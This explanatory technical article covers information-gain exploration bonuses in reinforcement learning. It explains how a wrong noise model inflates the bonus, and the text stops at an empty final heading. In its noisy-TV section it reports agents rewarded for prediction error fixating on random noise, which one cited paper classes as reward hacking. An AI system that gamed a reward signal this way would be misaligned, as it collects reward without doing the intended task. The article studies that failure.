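# Information gain that does not run out when a model mistakes noise for something learnable

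## What are aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and information gain?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Where reward is rare, random trials may never find it, so researchers often add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting states that the agent calculates to be informative. One long-standing proposal bases the bonus on information gain, the amount by which a new observation changes the agent's probabilities about how its environment works. This bonus should reach satiation, meaning it fades to zero once there is nothing left to learn. Whether it does depends on how well the agent separates what it does not yet know from what nobody could predict.

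### Two kinds of uncertainty in one coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with a fixed probability p that the agent does not know. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) uses this example to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about p is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and can be removed with more data. As the agent sees more flips, its beliefs about p concentrate around the true value. The randomness of the next flip does not change, so even someone who already knows p is uncertain about the result. That uncertainty is called aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the process itself, which more data cannot reduce.

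Bayesian statistics describes this learning with a prior, a noise model and a posterior. The prior is the agent's probabilities over p before any flip. A uniform prior treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The noise model, or likelihood, gives the probability of each outcome for given parameters. For the coin, each flip lands heads with probability p, independently of the others. The posterior is the agent's probabilities over the parameters after it has seen the data. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product.

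A coin's bias completely determines the scatter of its independent flips, which leaves little room for error in the noise model. A thermometer leaves more room, because the modeler has to decide how far its readings stray from the true temperature, usually by assuming a bell curve (a Gaussian) with some variance. Noise is homoskedastic if its variance is the same everywhere, and heteroskedastic if its variance depends on the state, as with a sensor that jitters more in a hot room than in a cold one. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the data. A thermometer model with the wrong fixed variance is therefore misspecified, no matter how well it tracks the temperature.

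The agent must also give some probability to more than one hypothesis. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) contrasts a learner that commits to a single probabilistic hypothesis with a Bayesian agent. The first can represent only aleatoric uncertainty. The Bayesian agent spreads probability over many hypotheses, and therefore over many predictions.

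### Putting a number on what an observation teaches

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the first and the second. It equals zero when the two coincide and is positive otherwise. Realised information gain, or Bayesian surprise, is the KL divergence from the old posterior to the new one after the agent has made an observation y:

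realised gain = KL( p(θ | y) ‖ p(θ) ) = average over p(θ | y) of ln [ p(θ | y) / p(θ) ]

Here θ is the parameters, and p(θ) is the agent's probabilities for them just before it sees y, after updating on all earlier data. For the coin, a uniform prior has density 1 at every p, and after one head the density is 2p. The information gain is the integral of 2p ln(2p) from 0 to 1, which is ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.193 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

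Before the flip the agent cannot know y, but it can average the gain over the outcomes that its own model predicts. That average is the expected information gain. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive a more convenient form of it for an agent that is about to take an action. For a general outcome y the steps are these:

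1. Write p(y) for the averaged prediction, which mixes the predictions p(y | θ) of all parameter settings in proportion to their probability. The expected gain is the realised gain averaged over y drawn from p(y).
2. Drawing y from p(y) and then θ from p(θ | y) produces the same pairs, with the same frequencies, as drawing θ from p(θ) and then y from p(y | θ). The expected gain is therefore the average of ln [ p(θ | y) / p(θ) ] over such pairs.
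3. By Bayes' rule, p(θ | y) / p(θ) = p(y | θ) / p(y). The quantity to average becomes ln p(y | θ) − ln p(y).
4. Entropy, written H, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability. The average of −ln p(y) is thus H[p(y)], and the average of ln p(y | θ) is minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Hence:

expected gain = H[ p(y) ] − average over p(θ) of H[ p(y | θ) ]

The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, because it would remain even for someone who knew θ. Subtracting the aleatoric part from the total gives the epistemic part, which Hofman and colleagues identify with the mutual information between the parameters and the outcome.

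The figures below come from applying the formula to a coin with a true bias of 0.7, assuming a uniform prior and flips that match that bias exactly. All entropies are in nats.

| Flips seen | Heads | Standard deviation of the posterior over p | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Average entropy of the individual predictions | Expected gain from the next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.289 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
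| 10 | 7 | 0.131 | 0.637 | 0.597 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.014 | 0.6112 | 0.6107 | 0.0005 |

In the first row, the expected gain equals the realised gain found above because, under a uniform prior, a head and a tail give the same gain. By the last row, almost all of the uncertainty about the next flip is aleatoric.

Caron and colleagues define realised gain as the drop in the entropy of the agent's probabilities over θ, while others use the KL divergence. The two are equal when averaged over the model's own predicted outcomes, but they can differ for a single outcome. A surprising observation may leave the agent less certain than before, which makes the entropy drop negative, whereas the KL divergence is never negative.

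### Turning the quantities into a reward

The usual recipe adds the bonus to the reward from the task, with a weight η that sets how strongly the agent explores:

total reward = task reward + η × bonus

The agent then learns to maximise the sum. If the bonus never fades, the agent is always solving a different problem from the one its designers set. Caron and colleagues warn that this can lead it away from the best solution to the task.

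Researchers have defined the bonus in several ways. A prediction-error bonus compares the model's prediction with the outcome. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the negative log of the probability the model gave the observed outcome, and in practice uses the squared error, which corresponds to a Gaussian with fixed variance. An information-gain bonus rewards the realised or expected change in the posterior.

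Ensemble disagreement, the spread between the predictions of several models trained on the same task, is a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained five networks from different starting weights and on different random resamples of the data, and used the variance of their predictions as the agent's reward. They argue that every model, given enough data, learns to predict the mean of a random outcome, so the variance between models drops. If the models output probability distributions instead of single predictions, the entropy formula applies to them directly, with the models taking the place of draws from the posterior. Caron and colleagues show that the expected gain then becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of disagreement between distributions.

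A fair coin illustrates the difference. Suppose an agent codes heads as 1 and tails as 0, and sees 5 heads in the first 10 flips and 500 in the first 1,000. Its best forecast is 0.5 at both points, so its squared prediction error is still 0.25 on every flip. Expected information gain, however, falls from 0.040 to 0.0005 nats. The variance across an ensemble whose members each average their own resample of the flips would also fall, from about 0.025 to 0.00025.

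### Why prediction error pays for noise

That constant 0.25 is the problem. Even with a perfect model of a random environment, the expected bonus equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent will seek out whatever is most random, as Burda and colleagues point out. The standard illustration is the noisy TV, a screen that shows something unpredictable whenever the agent acts on it. Burda and colleagues put one in a nine-room maze with a reward in the room furthest from the start. They gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The TV slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently if they trained for long enough. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes TV-watching as reward hacking because the agent collects the bonus without increasing the value of what it knows.

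*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) includes a clean test on a 30-by-30 grid. Half the cells show a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, and the other half show fresh random pixels on every visit. An agent rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps. Its final error on that half averaged 7.11 over five runs, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. The grid is a toy environment, and the agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary, so the size of the gap should not be generalized to richer environments.

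Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed prediction error as a curiosity reward in 1991, ran into the problem almost immediately. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first remedy was to reward errors that shrink over time rather than all errors. Information gain is a more principled version of the same idea. It gives no reward for an outcome that leaves the posterior unchanged, however unpredictable the outcome is.

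Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, applied that idea to neural networks and continuous control. Their agent models its environment with a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The bonus is the KL divergence between the weight distributions after and before a new transition. The exact posterior is too hard to compute for such a network, so they approximate it with independent Gaussians. The method did much better than simple heuristics on tasks with very sparse reward. However, they did not design their experiments to test resistance to noise, and the case for information gain as a solution to the noisy TV problem rested mainly on the formula.

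### The subtraction happens inside the model

Both terms of that formula come from the agent's own model. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the randomness that the noise model allows for, which may differ from the randomness in the world. The subtraction works well when the noise model fits. Caron and colleagues illustrate this with a regression problem in which the noise is much stronger in the middle of the range. Predictive entropy peaks there, but expected information gain stays low because the data are plentiful and each network in their ensemble outputs a distribution rather than a single value.

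In the thermometer example, suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, but the agent's noise model fixes it at 1. The inflation factor R is the true noise variance divided by the assumed one, here 4/1 = 4. The agent trusts each reading too much, so its posterior over the temperature is too narrow for the evidence. New readings keep landing further from the estimate than the noise model predicts, and each one shifts the estimate by a large amount relative to the width of the posterior. The KL divergence measures the shift relative to that width, so ordinary noise registers as learning.

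This step is easy to miss in the definitions. Houthooft and colleagues equate the mutual information with the KL divergence averaged over next states drawn from the true dynamics. The derivation above averages over outcomes drawn from the agent's own prediction instead. The two averages are guaranteed to agree only if that prediction is correct.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible "given the observation model". They treat the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side under different models. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that expected information gain is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that it can be badly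 wrong. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) gives the mismatch between model and world its own term. An agent can compute the aleatoric and epistemic terms from its model alone, but computing the mismatch term generally requires knowledge of the true distribution, which the agent lacks.

Mutual information can persist even when a model estimates the noise correctly. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) divides it into a part that more data of the same kind will remove and a part that only a richer kind of data can reduce. For example, an agent that has only seen a switch in the "off" position will not learn what "on" does by watching the switch stay off for longer.

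### Three degrees of failure

How much harm a wrong model does depends on how the bonus behaves in the long run, and the coin is the benchmark for this. After n flips, the expected gain from one more flip is roughly 1/(2n) nats. Averaged over the prior, the gains from the first 1,000 flips total about 3.0 nats, and each further tenfold increase in flips adds only about 1.15. If there is a finite list of candidate coins, the total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, which is 0.693 nats for two equally likely candidates.

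In the mildest failure, the bonus is too large but fades at the normal rate. If it is four times too large, the bonus for the thousandth flip is 0.002 nats instead of 0.0005, and it takes four times as many flips to fall to any given level. The agent wastes time on the extra flips but eventually moves on.

At the next degree, the total information gain eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of what a correct model would allow, even though individual gains may become small or vanish for long stretches. The total gain from that part of the environment then has no finite limit.

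At worst, the bonus never falls below some positive floor, however much data the agent collects. The total bonus then grows in proportion to the number of visits. With a floor of just 0.01 nats per flip, the agent would receive at least 100 nats over 10,000 flips of a coin, compared with about 4.2 nats under a correct model.

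## Why should information gain run out, and what must be true for it to do so?

If an agent's model is correct, the information it expects to gain about a fixed unknown with discrete possible values adds up to no more than its initial uncertainty about that unknown. A bonus based on this expected gain therefore cannot stay above a fixed positive level forever. A weaker argument covers unknowns with a continuous range of values. Both arguments rest on assumptions that can fail if the agent's noise model is wrong.

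### The entropy of the prior caps the total

Let θ be a fixed parameter with a finite or countably infinite list of possible values, and suppose the entropy of the prior over that list is finite. The bound takes three steps:

1. Averaged over the outcomes that the agent predicts, the information gain from an observation equals the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior.
2. The posterior after one observation is the starting point for the next. When the expected drops are added up, all the intermediate entropies cancel, and the total over n observations is H[ p(θ) ] minus the average of H[ p(θ | y₁ … yₙ) ].
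3. Entropy over a list of values is never negative, so the total cannot exceed H[ p(θ) ].

The cancellation in step 2 is the chain rule for mutual information. It holds however the agent picks its actions, as long as each choice depends only on what the agent has already seen.

A yes-or-no question with even odds can therefore yield at most one bit (0.693 nats). Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.7 or 0.3, with each equally likely. For the first flip, the average of the two candidates' predictions has an entropy of 0.693 nats and each candidate's own prediction has an entropy of 0.611, so the agent expects to gain 0.082 nats. As the flips continue, the total expected gain approaches 0.693 nats but never exceeds it, so on average at most 69 flips can have an expected gain of 0.01 nats or more.

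With infinitely many candidates, the prior's entropy can be infinite, so the argument has to assume that it is finite. For example, a prior that gives the candidates probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has an entropy of exactly two bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents that learn in arbitrary environments, credits Tor Lattimore with the general result that total information gain converges over an infinite future if the prior has finite entropy.

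All these averages run over outcomes that the agent itself predicts. Extending the bound to the real world takes one more fact, which the thesis uses in a related proof. If the agent gives the true environment a prior probability w, its averaged prediction gives every sequence of outcomes at least w times its true probability. Expected gains are never negative, so their real-world average is at most 1/w times the agent's own average, and the total is at most H[ p(θ) ] / w. For the two coins, this limit is 0.693 / 0.5, or 1.39 nats. For one coin among a thousand equally likely candidates, it is about 6,900 nats, which is very loose but still finite. If the true environment is not on the agent's list, w is zero and the bound sets no limit.

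### A temperature never runs out of decimal places

A continuous parameter can always be pinned down more finely, so the total gain has no ceiling. It grows very slowly, however. Take a thermometer whose readings scatter around the true temperature with a variance of s², and an agent that knows this and starts from a Gaussian prior with variance v. After n readings, the posterior variance is 1 / (1/v + n/s²). The entropy of a Gaussian depends on half the logarithm of its variance, so the total expected gain is

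total gain = ½ ln( 1 + n v / s² )

The figures below assume a prior standard deviation of 10 degrees and readings that scatter by 1 degree.

| Readings seen | Total expected gain so far (nats) | Expected gain from the next reading (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 3.45 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 5.76 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.21 | 0.0000005 |

Each time the posterior's standard deviation halves, the agent gains one bit of information. The agent can always learn another bit, but once the prior no longer matters, each one requires quadrupling the total number of readings.

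Logarithmic growth in total information gain is typical. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a general rate for the extra log-loss a Bayesian incurs by not knowing the best parameter setting in advance, where log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For standard families with k parameters, this extra loss is (k/2) ln n, up to a constant. When the model is correct, averaging the extra loss over the prior gives exactly the total expected information gain.

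When the agent repeats the same kind of observation, the gain from each step must fall towards zero because total information gain grows slowly. Under a correct model, the average expected gain never increases from one repeat to the next, because each repeat starts from at least as much knowledge as the one before. The n-th gain is therefore no larger than the average of the first n gains, which is roughly (k/2) ln n divided by n.

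### A guarantee for agents that learn how the world moves

Caron and colleagues prove a version for agents that model an environment's dynamics. They assume that

next state = f(state, action) + noise, with the noise drawn from a Gaussian of mean 0 and variance σ²

The function f may be arbitrarily complicated, but σ² is the same in every state, and the agent has a prior over both. Their Proposition 3.1 assumes posterior consistency, meaning that as transitions accumulate, the total posterior probability of pairs (f, σ²) beyond any fixed distance from the true pair goes to zero. Under this assumption, they conclude, the information gain from one more transition also goes to zero in probability, and the agent's value estimates return to those of the original task.

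The last step of the proof is informal. Caron and colleagues argue that once the posterior has collapsed onto a point, a new transition cannot change it, so the entropies before and after are equal and cancel. For a continuous parameter, though, both entropies fall towards minus infinity as the posterior collapses, and their difference need not shrink to zero. If a thermometer improves with use so that each reading multiplies the posterior's precision (one over the variance) by four, the posterior still collapses onto the true temperature, yet every reading yields exactly one bit. A constant σ² excludes this example, and the table above shows the gain fading in the simplest case that it allows. But the gain fades there because each reading carries limited information, which consistency alone does not guarantee.

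Proposition 3.3 adds a speed. It assumes that the agent's prior over f is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs, with a standard rule called the Matérn kernel for how the similarity falls with distance. The gain then goes to zero at the rate

n^( −1 / (2 + |X|/α) )

where n is the number of transitions, |X| is the number of input dimensions (state and action together) and α measures the smoothness of f, roughly the number of derivatives it has. With two inputs and α = 2 the exponent is −1/3, so halving the rate takes 8 times as much data. With ten inputs it is −1/7, and halving takes 128 times as much. A bonus based on visit counts usually falls as one over the square root of the number of visits to a state and action, so halving it takes four times as many visits, but that count starts afresh for every pair.

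The rate describes how fast the posterior approaches the truth, and Caron and colleagues apply it to the gain. In the thermometer example, the gain falls as 1/n, which is faster than the formula allows for any smoothness, so the formula is better read as a cautious estimate than as a forecast. The formula also assumes that inputs arrive at random. Caron and colleagues note that an agent that chooses its inputs can sometimes do better. For example, active sampling achieves a rate of n^(−1/2) for some smooth convex functions with α = 2, while the random-sampling rate worsens with every added dimension.

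### The assumption that a wrong noise model breaks

The guarantee depends on several conditions, some of which Caron and colleagues state and some of which are implicit in the set-up:

- The parameter is fixed. If f drifted, old data would go stale and the agent would always have something new to learn.
- The truth lies in the KL support of the prior. For every tolerance, however small, the prior gives positive probability to the set of models whose KL divergence from the true distribution is below that tolerance.
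- The data can separate the truth from its rivals. Technically, there must be statistical tests whose error probabilities shrink exponentially with the amount of data. Two versions of f that differ only in rooms the agent never enters would fail this condition.
- The agent computes the posterior exactly. For a neural network it has to approximate.

The second and third conditions come from a 1965 theorem by Lorraine Schwartz, which proves that they imply consistency. A wrong noise model violates the second condition.

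Suppose a thermometer model assumes a fixed variance, and the true variance is R times the assumed one. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the model with the right temperature is ½(R − 1 − ln R), and every other temperature gives a larger divergence. For R = 4, the divergence is 0.81 nats per reading. The prior therefore gives zero probability to models within, say, 0.5 nats of the truth, and no number of readings can make that probability positive.

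Letting the agent learn σ² solves the problem in this case, because the true variance is then among the candidates, but not when the noise is heteroskedastic. Suppose half the readings come from a room where the variance is 1 and half from a room where it is 4, but the model uses a single variance for both. The best single value is 2.5, and the remaining divergence is ½(ln 2.5 − ½ ln 4), about 0.11 nats per reading. Caron and colleagues assume a single σ² in their propositions, so their proof does not cover their own regression example, in which the noise varies across the input range.

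These conditions guarantee that the bonus will run out, but it can also run out when one of them fails. For example, an agent that fixes the variance at the wrong value can still settle on the right temperature.

### Knowledge-seeking agents and the detuned television

The same condition determines whether a more ambitious agent gets stuck on noise. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent with no task reward, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent seeks entropy, which means it values a course of action by how unpredictable the resulting observations are under its averaged prediction. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that this agent works only in deterministic environments, and that in others it may mistake noise for information and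 watch a detuned TV forever.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaces entropy with expected information gain as the quantity the agent maximises. The paper shows that the new agent does not count noise as information, and that it even learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The older agent maximises the entropy of the averaged prediction, while the new one maximises that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

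*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid world where a noise source next to the starting square emits uniformly random observations. The entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise constantly, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

The grid world was designed to be hard for the entropy-seekers, and the information-seeker has the advantage that its class of candidate environments can represent the noise. Orseau and colleagues guarantee this advantage in theory by including every stochastic environment that a computer could simulate, but so broad a class makes the agent impractical. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows that a computer can approach near-optimal behaviour for this agent only in the limit, through a series of guesses that eventually stops changing, with no sign of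 when it has stopped.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that seeking information and seeking entropy become the same goal when the class is narrowed to deterministic environments, because the individual predictions then have no entropy to subtract. For example, an agent with such a class might observe a fair coin, with each hypothesis being a finite string of heads and tails followed by tails forever. The prior gives string length k probability 1/2ᵏ and treats all strings of that length as equally likely. The choice of length has two bits of entropy and the choice of string adds two more on average, so the entropy of the prior is at most four bits.

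The agent should therefore expect to gain no more than four bits in total. But whenever the coin has just landed heads, every surviving hypothesis has a string at least as long as the sequence so far. The averaged prediction then gives another head a probability of 1/4, and the expected gain is the entropy of that prediction, 0.81 bits. A fair coin lands heads half the time, so the expected gain keeps returning to 0.81 bits, however many heads have already come up. The realised gain averages about two bits per flip. The four-bit bound is calculated correctly, but it is an average over sequences that end in an unbroken run of tails, which a fair coin never produces.

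Where the class contains the true environment, researchers have used the bound to design exploration schedules. Lattimore's BayesExp, which *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* adapts, explores only while the information still available exceeds a threshold that shrinks towards zero, and the fraction of time it spends exploring also goes to zero. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), the probability of exploring goes to zero because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) applies the idea to an agent that explores by handing control to a human mentor. The probability of a handover is at most a constant times the information the agent expects to gain from it, and the proof uses the entropy of the prior to show that the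 expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite. All three designs rely on information gain running out, so if the class omits the true environment, exploration is no longer guaranteed to wind down.

### What a Bayesian believes about her own future learning

Grünwald and van Ommen approach the question from the statistician's side. Their main subject is regression with a wrong noise model, but they also prove a theorem about what a Bayesian must believe before she sees any data. It uses a quantity called the mixability gap. After an outcome y, the gap compares two losses:

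mixability gap = average over p(θ) of [ −ln p(y | θ) ] − [ −ln p(y) ]

Here p(θ) is the posterior just before y. The first term is the average log-loss of the individual parameter settings, and the second is the log-loss of their averaged prediction. The gap is never negative, and it is zero when all the settings that still have posterior probability give y the same probability.

Bayes' rule turns this into something familiar. Since p(y | θ) / p(y) equals p(θ | y) / p(θ), the gap is the realised information gain with the old and new posteriors exchanged:

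mixability gap = KL( p(θ) ‖ p(θ | y) )

If a coin with a uniform prior on its probability of heads lands heads once, the average individual loss is 1 nat and the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.693 nats. The gap between them is 0.307 nats, while the realised gain is 0.193 nats. The gap and the realised gain are close when an observation barely moves the posterior. Expected information gain differs from both because it averages over predicted outcomes, whereas they depend on the outcome that occurred.

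Theorem 1 in their paper requires a countable list of parameter settings. The probabilities that any two settings give to the same outcome must never differ by more than some fixed factor. For some power below 1, the prior probabilities raised to that power must also have a finite sum, which is a slightly stronger condition than finite entropy. Under these conditions, a Bayesian who trusts her model and prior considers slow learning very unlikely. Her probability that the expected gap at observation n exceeds a constant times (ln n)/n falls faster than any chosen power of 1/n. Her probability that the sum of the gaps outgrows any given power of n above zero also goes to zero.

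Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that a large cumulative gap "strongly indicates misspecification", but add that the theorem does not apply to their own regression problem. It also does not apply to the thermometer, because the ratio between the densities of two Gaussians with different means grows without limit in the tails. Grünwald and van Ommen expect the theorem to extend to models with sufficiently thin tails, but they do not prove this.

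### Persistent gain counts against the model

A cruder version of the same inference needs none of the theorem's special conditions. Under the agent's own model, the average total realised gain equals the total expected gain. The probability that a nonnegative quantity is at least K times its average is at most 1/K, so the agent must assign a probability of at most 1% to collecting 100 times the gain it expected.

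For a yes-or-no question with even odds, 100 times the expected total is 69.3 nats. An agent that keeps gaining 0.01 nats per visit reaches that after 6,930 visits. For the thermometer with the prior used above, the expected total after 100,000 readings is 8.1 nats. An average gain of 0.01 nats per reading would total 1,000 nats, which has a probability of at most 0.8% under the model. Such totals are possible because a move of the posterior away from the truth counts as a gain, as does a move back.

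The inference applies only to a fixed parameter. An agent that keeps finding new rooms will keep gaining information even with a good model, so its gain must be compared with the total expected for the same parameter. A large excess also doesn't identify its cause, which may be a wrong noise model, a drifting parameter, a prior that gave the truth a minuscule probability, or a poor approximation of the posterior.

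A gain that fades normally does not show that the model is right either. An ordinary Bayesian agent makes no such comparison unless its designers add one. Bayes' rule keeps moving probability between the hypotheses in the model even when all of them are wrong about the noise. Grünwald and van Ommen treat model checking as a separate part of Bayesian practice, because collecting more data and updating again is not enough when predictions and observations disagree badly.

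## How much does a wrong noise level inflate information gain?

When an agent estimates a single fixed mean and underestimates the noise variance by a factor of R, its average realised gain is roughly R times too large. The gain still falls in inverse proportion to the number of observations, so the agent loses interest, but about R times later than it should. The underestimate does not affect expected gain in the same model.

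### Deriving the inflation

Suppose an agent estimates a fixed temperature from independent thermometer readings. Its noise model gives the readings a variance of s², but their true variance is R times s². It starts from a flat prior, which favours no temperature over any other, and has seen n readings with an average of m. The gain from the next reading, y, takes four steps to work out:

1. After n readings the posterior is a Gaussian with mean m and variance s²/n. The new reading moves the mean by (y − m)/(n + 1) and reduces the variance to s²/(n + 1).
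2. The KL divergence between two Gaussians has a closed form, which *Fast Bayesian experimental design* (2017) gives for a prior and a posterior. The gain is ½ [ ln(old variance / new variance) + new variance / old variance − 1 + (shift of the mean)² / old variance ].
3. The first term is ln(1 + 1/n), and the next two add up to −1/(n + 1). These terms depend only on the number of readings.
4. The true noise enters through the shift. The reading y scatters with variance R s² and the average m with variance R s²/n, so (y − m)² averages R s² (1 + 1/n). The squared shift therefore averages R s² / (n(n + 1)), and dividing by the old variance leaves R/(n + 1).

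Hence:

average realised gain = ½ [ ln(1 + 1/n) − 1/(n + 1) + R/(n + 1) ] nats

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) has an exact formula for the gain from a single noisy measurement of an unknown function. Setting the variance of the agent's belief to s²/n and averaging over the true noise gives the same result.

The expression equals ½ ln(1 + 1/n) plus (R − 1)/(2(n + 1)). The first term is the average gain for an agent with the right variance. The second is the error, which is positive if the agent underestimates the noise and negative if it overestimates it. In the table, the agent assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, while the true standard deviation is 1, 5 or 0.2 degrees.

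| Readings so far | Correct noise level, R = 1 | Noise underestimated, R = 25 | Noise overestimated, R = 1/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 6.35 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.0477 | 1.14 | 0.0040 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.124 | 0.00022 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.0125 | 0.000020 |
| 10,000 | 0.000050 | 0.00125 | 0.0000020 |

The gain in the R = 25 column starts at 18 times the gain in the R = 1 column, and the ratio approaches 25. The average gain drops below 0.01 nats after 50 readings with the right variance, but only after 1,250 with R = 25. Overestimating the noise has the opposite effect. After ten readings, the gain is already as low as a correct model's would be after about 124, so an agent that relies on it may move on too soon.

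The number of extra visits depends on how fast the bonus falls. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, analyse a bonus that falls as one over the square root of the number of visits. In their example, adding up separate bonuses along a chain of H states makes the total too large by a factor of √H, and the agent has to try the chain H times as often as a single-step alternative before the two bonuses match. With such a bonus, a 25-fold inflation would lead to 625 (25²) times as many visits.

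The direction of the KL divergence hardly matters. *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) and *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) both measure the divergence from the old distribution to the new one. The average is then ½ [ (1 + R)/n − ln(1 + 1/n) ], which at 100 readings is 0.0050 nats for R = 1 and 0.125 for R = 25. Baldi found that surprise about a Gaussian mean falls to roughly 1/(2n), but this holds on average only if the assumed variance is right; otherwise the average is roughly R/(2n).

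The bonus declines at the same rate whether the variance is right or wrong, so a wrong variance still gives a normal-looking plot of the bonus against the number of visits. Baldi warned that low surprise does not show that the model class is good.

### Expected gain does not change

For the thermometer, the averaged prediction has variance s²(1 + 1/n), and each individual prediction has variance s². The difference between their entropies is

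expected gain = ½ ln(1 + 1/n)

R does not appear in the expected gain because the agent averages over its own predicted readings, which have the scatter it assumes. The assumed variance s² also cancels. At 100 readings, the agent expects to gain 0.0050 nats however noisy the thermometer is, and an agent that knew the true variance would expect the same gain.

With the wrong variance, the average realised gain no longer matches the expected gain. For R = 25, the agent calculates an expected gain of 0.0050 nats from the next reading, but the realised gain averages 0.124 nats.

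The smaller figure is the better measure of what the agent has learned. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) describes a way to score a change of belief under a third distribution, such as the posterior that the true model would give. Here the score is the log ratio of the new posterior density to the old one, averaged under the correct posterior. For the thermometer it averages exactly ½ ln(1 + 1/n), whatever R is, so about 0.119 of the 0.124 nats are spurious.

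This score can be negative for a single reading, whereas every update counts as a gain under the KL divergence. With R = 25 and Gaussian noise, the score is negative for about two readings in three. Every reading narrows the agent's posterior, which is already too narrow. Unless the reading also shifts the mean far enough, the new posterior fits the correct one worse than the old one did.

Whether a wrong noise level inflates realised gain therefore depends on how the designer defines that gain. Caron and colleagues define it as the drop in the posterior's entropy. By that definition, each reading yields exactly ½ ln(1 + 1/n), because the width of this posterior depends only on the number of readings. The inflation appears only when the bonus also counts the movement of the mean, as the KL bonus in *VIME* does. Caron and colleagues prefer expected gain because planning requires a value in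 advance, and an agent can compute realised gain only "in retrospect", after updating its posterior. In this model, expected gain is also unaffected by the error in the noise level.

### Where looking ahead still goes wrong

The exact cancellation depends on the flat prior. If the prior is Gaussian with variance v, the expected gain becomes ½ ln( 1 + 1/(n + s²/v) ), so the assumed noise matters at first. With a prior standard deviation of 10 degrees, an agent that assumes 1 degree of scatter expects 2.31 nats from its first reading, while one that assumes 5 degrees expects 0.80. After ten readings, the figures are 0.048 and 0.047.

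A more serious problem arises when the agent can choose between instruments. Suppose its posterior over the temperature is correct, with a variance of 0.1, and it can take its next reading from one of two thermometers. Their noise variances are 1 and 25, but the agent assumes 1 for both. It expects to gain 0.048 nats from either, although the correct expected gain from the noisier thermometer is only 0.002 nats. Its forward-looking bonus for that instrument is about 24 times too large.

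In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, MacKay (1992) derives several measures of how informative a candidate measurement would be, and warns that they all depend on the hypothesis space being correct, which may be their main weakness. A wrong noise level violates that assumption. Expected gain still comes out right in the single-thermometer example because every reading has the same noise and the agent has no better instrument to choose, but this does not hold for wrong noise models in general.

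Underestimating the noise makes an agent rewarded for realised gain explore too much, but with other forward-looking bonuses it can make the agent explore too little. O'Donoghue and colleagues base exploration on the posterior variance of the agent's value estimates. For a single mean and a flat prior, this is the noise variance divided by n, the number of readings. An agent that assumes a noise variance of 1 when the truth is 25 therefore calculates a posterior variance of 0.01 after 100 readings, instead of the correct 0.25.

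### One variance for two rooms

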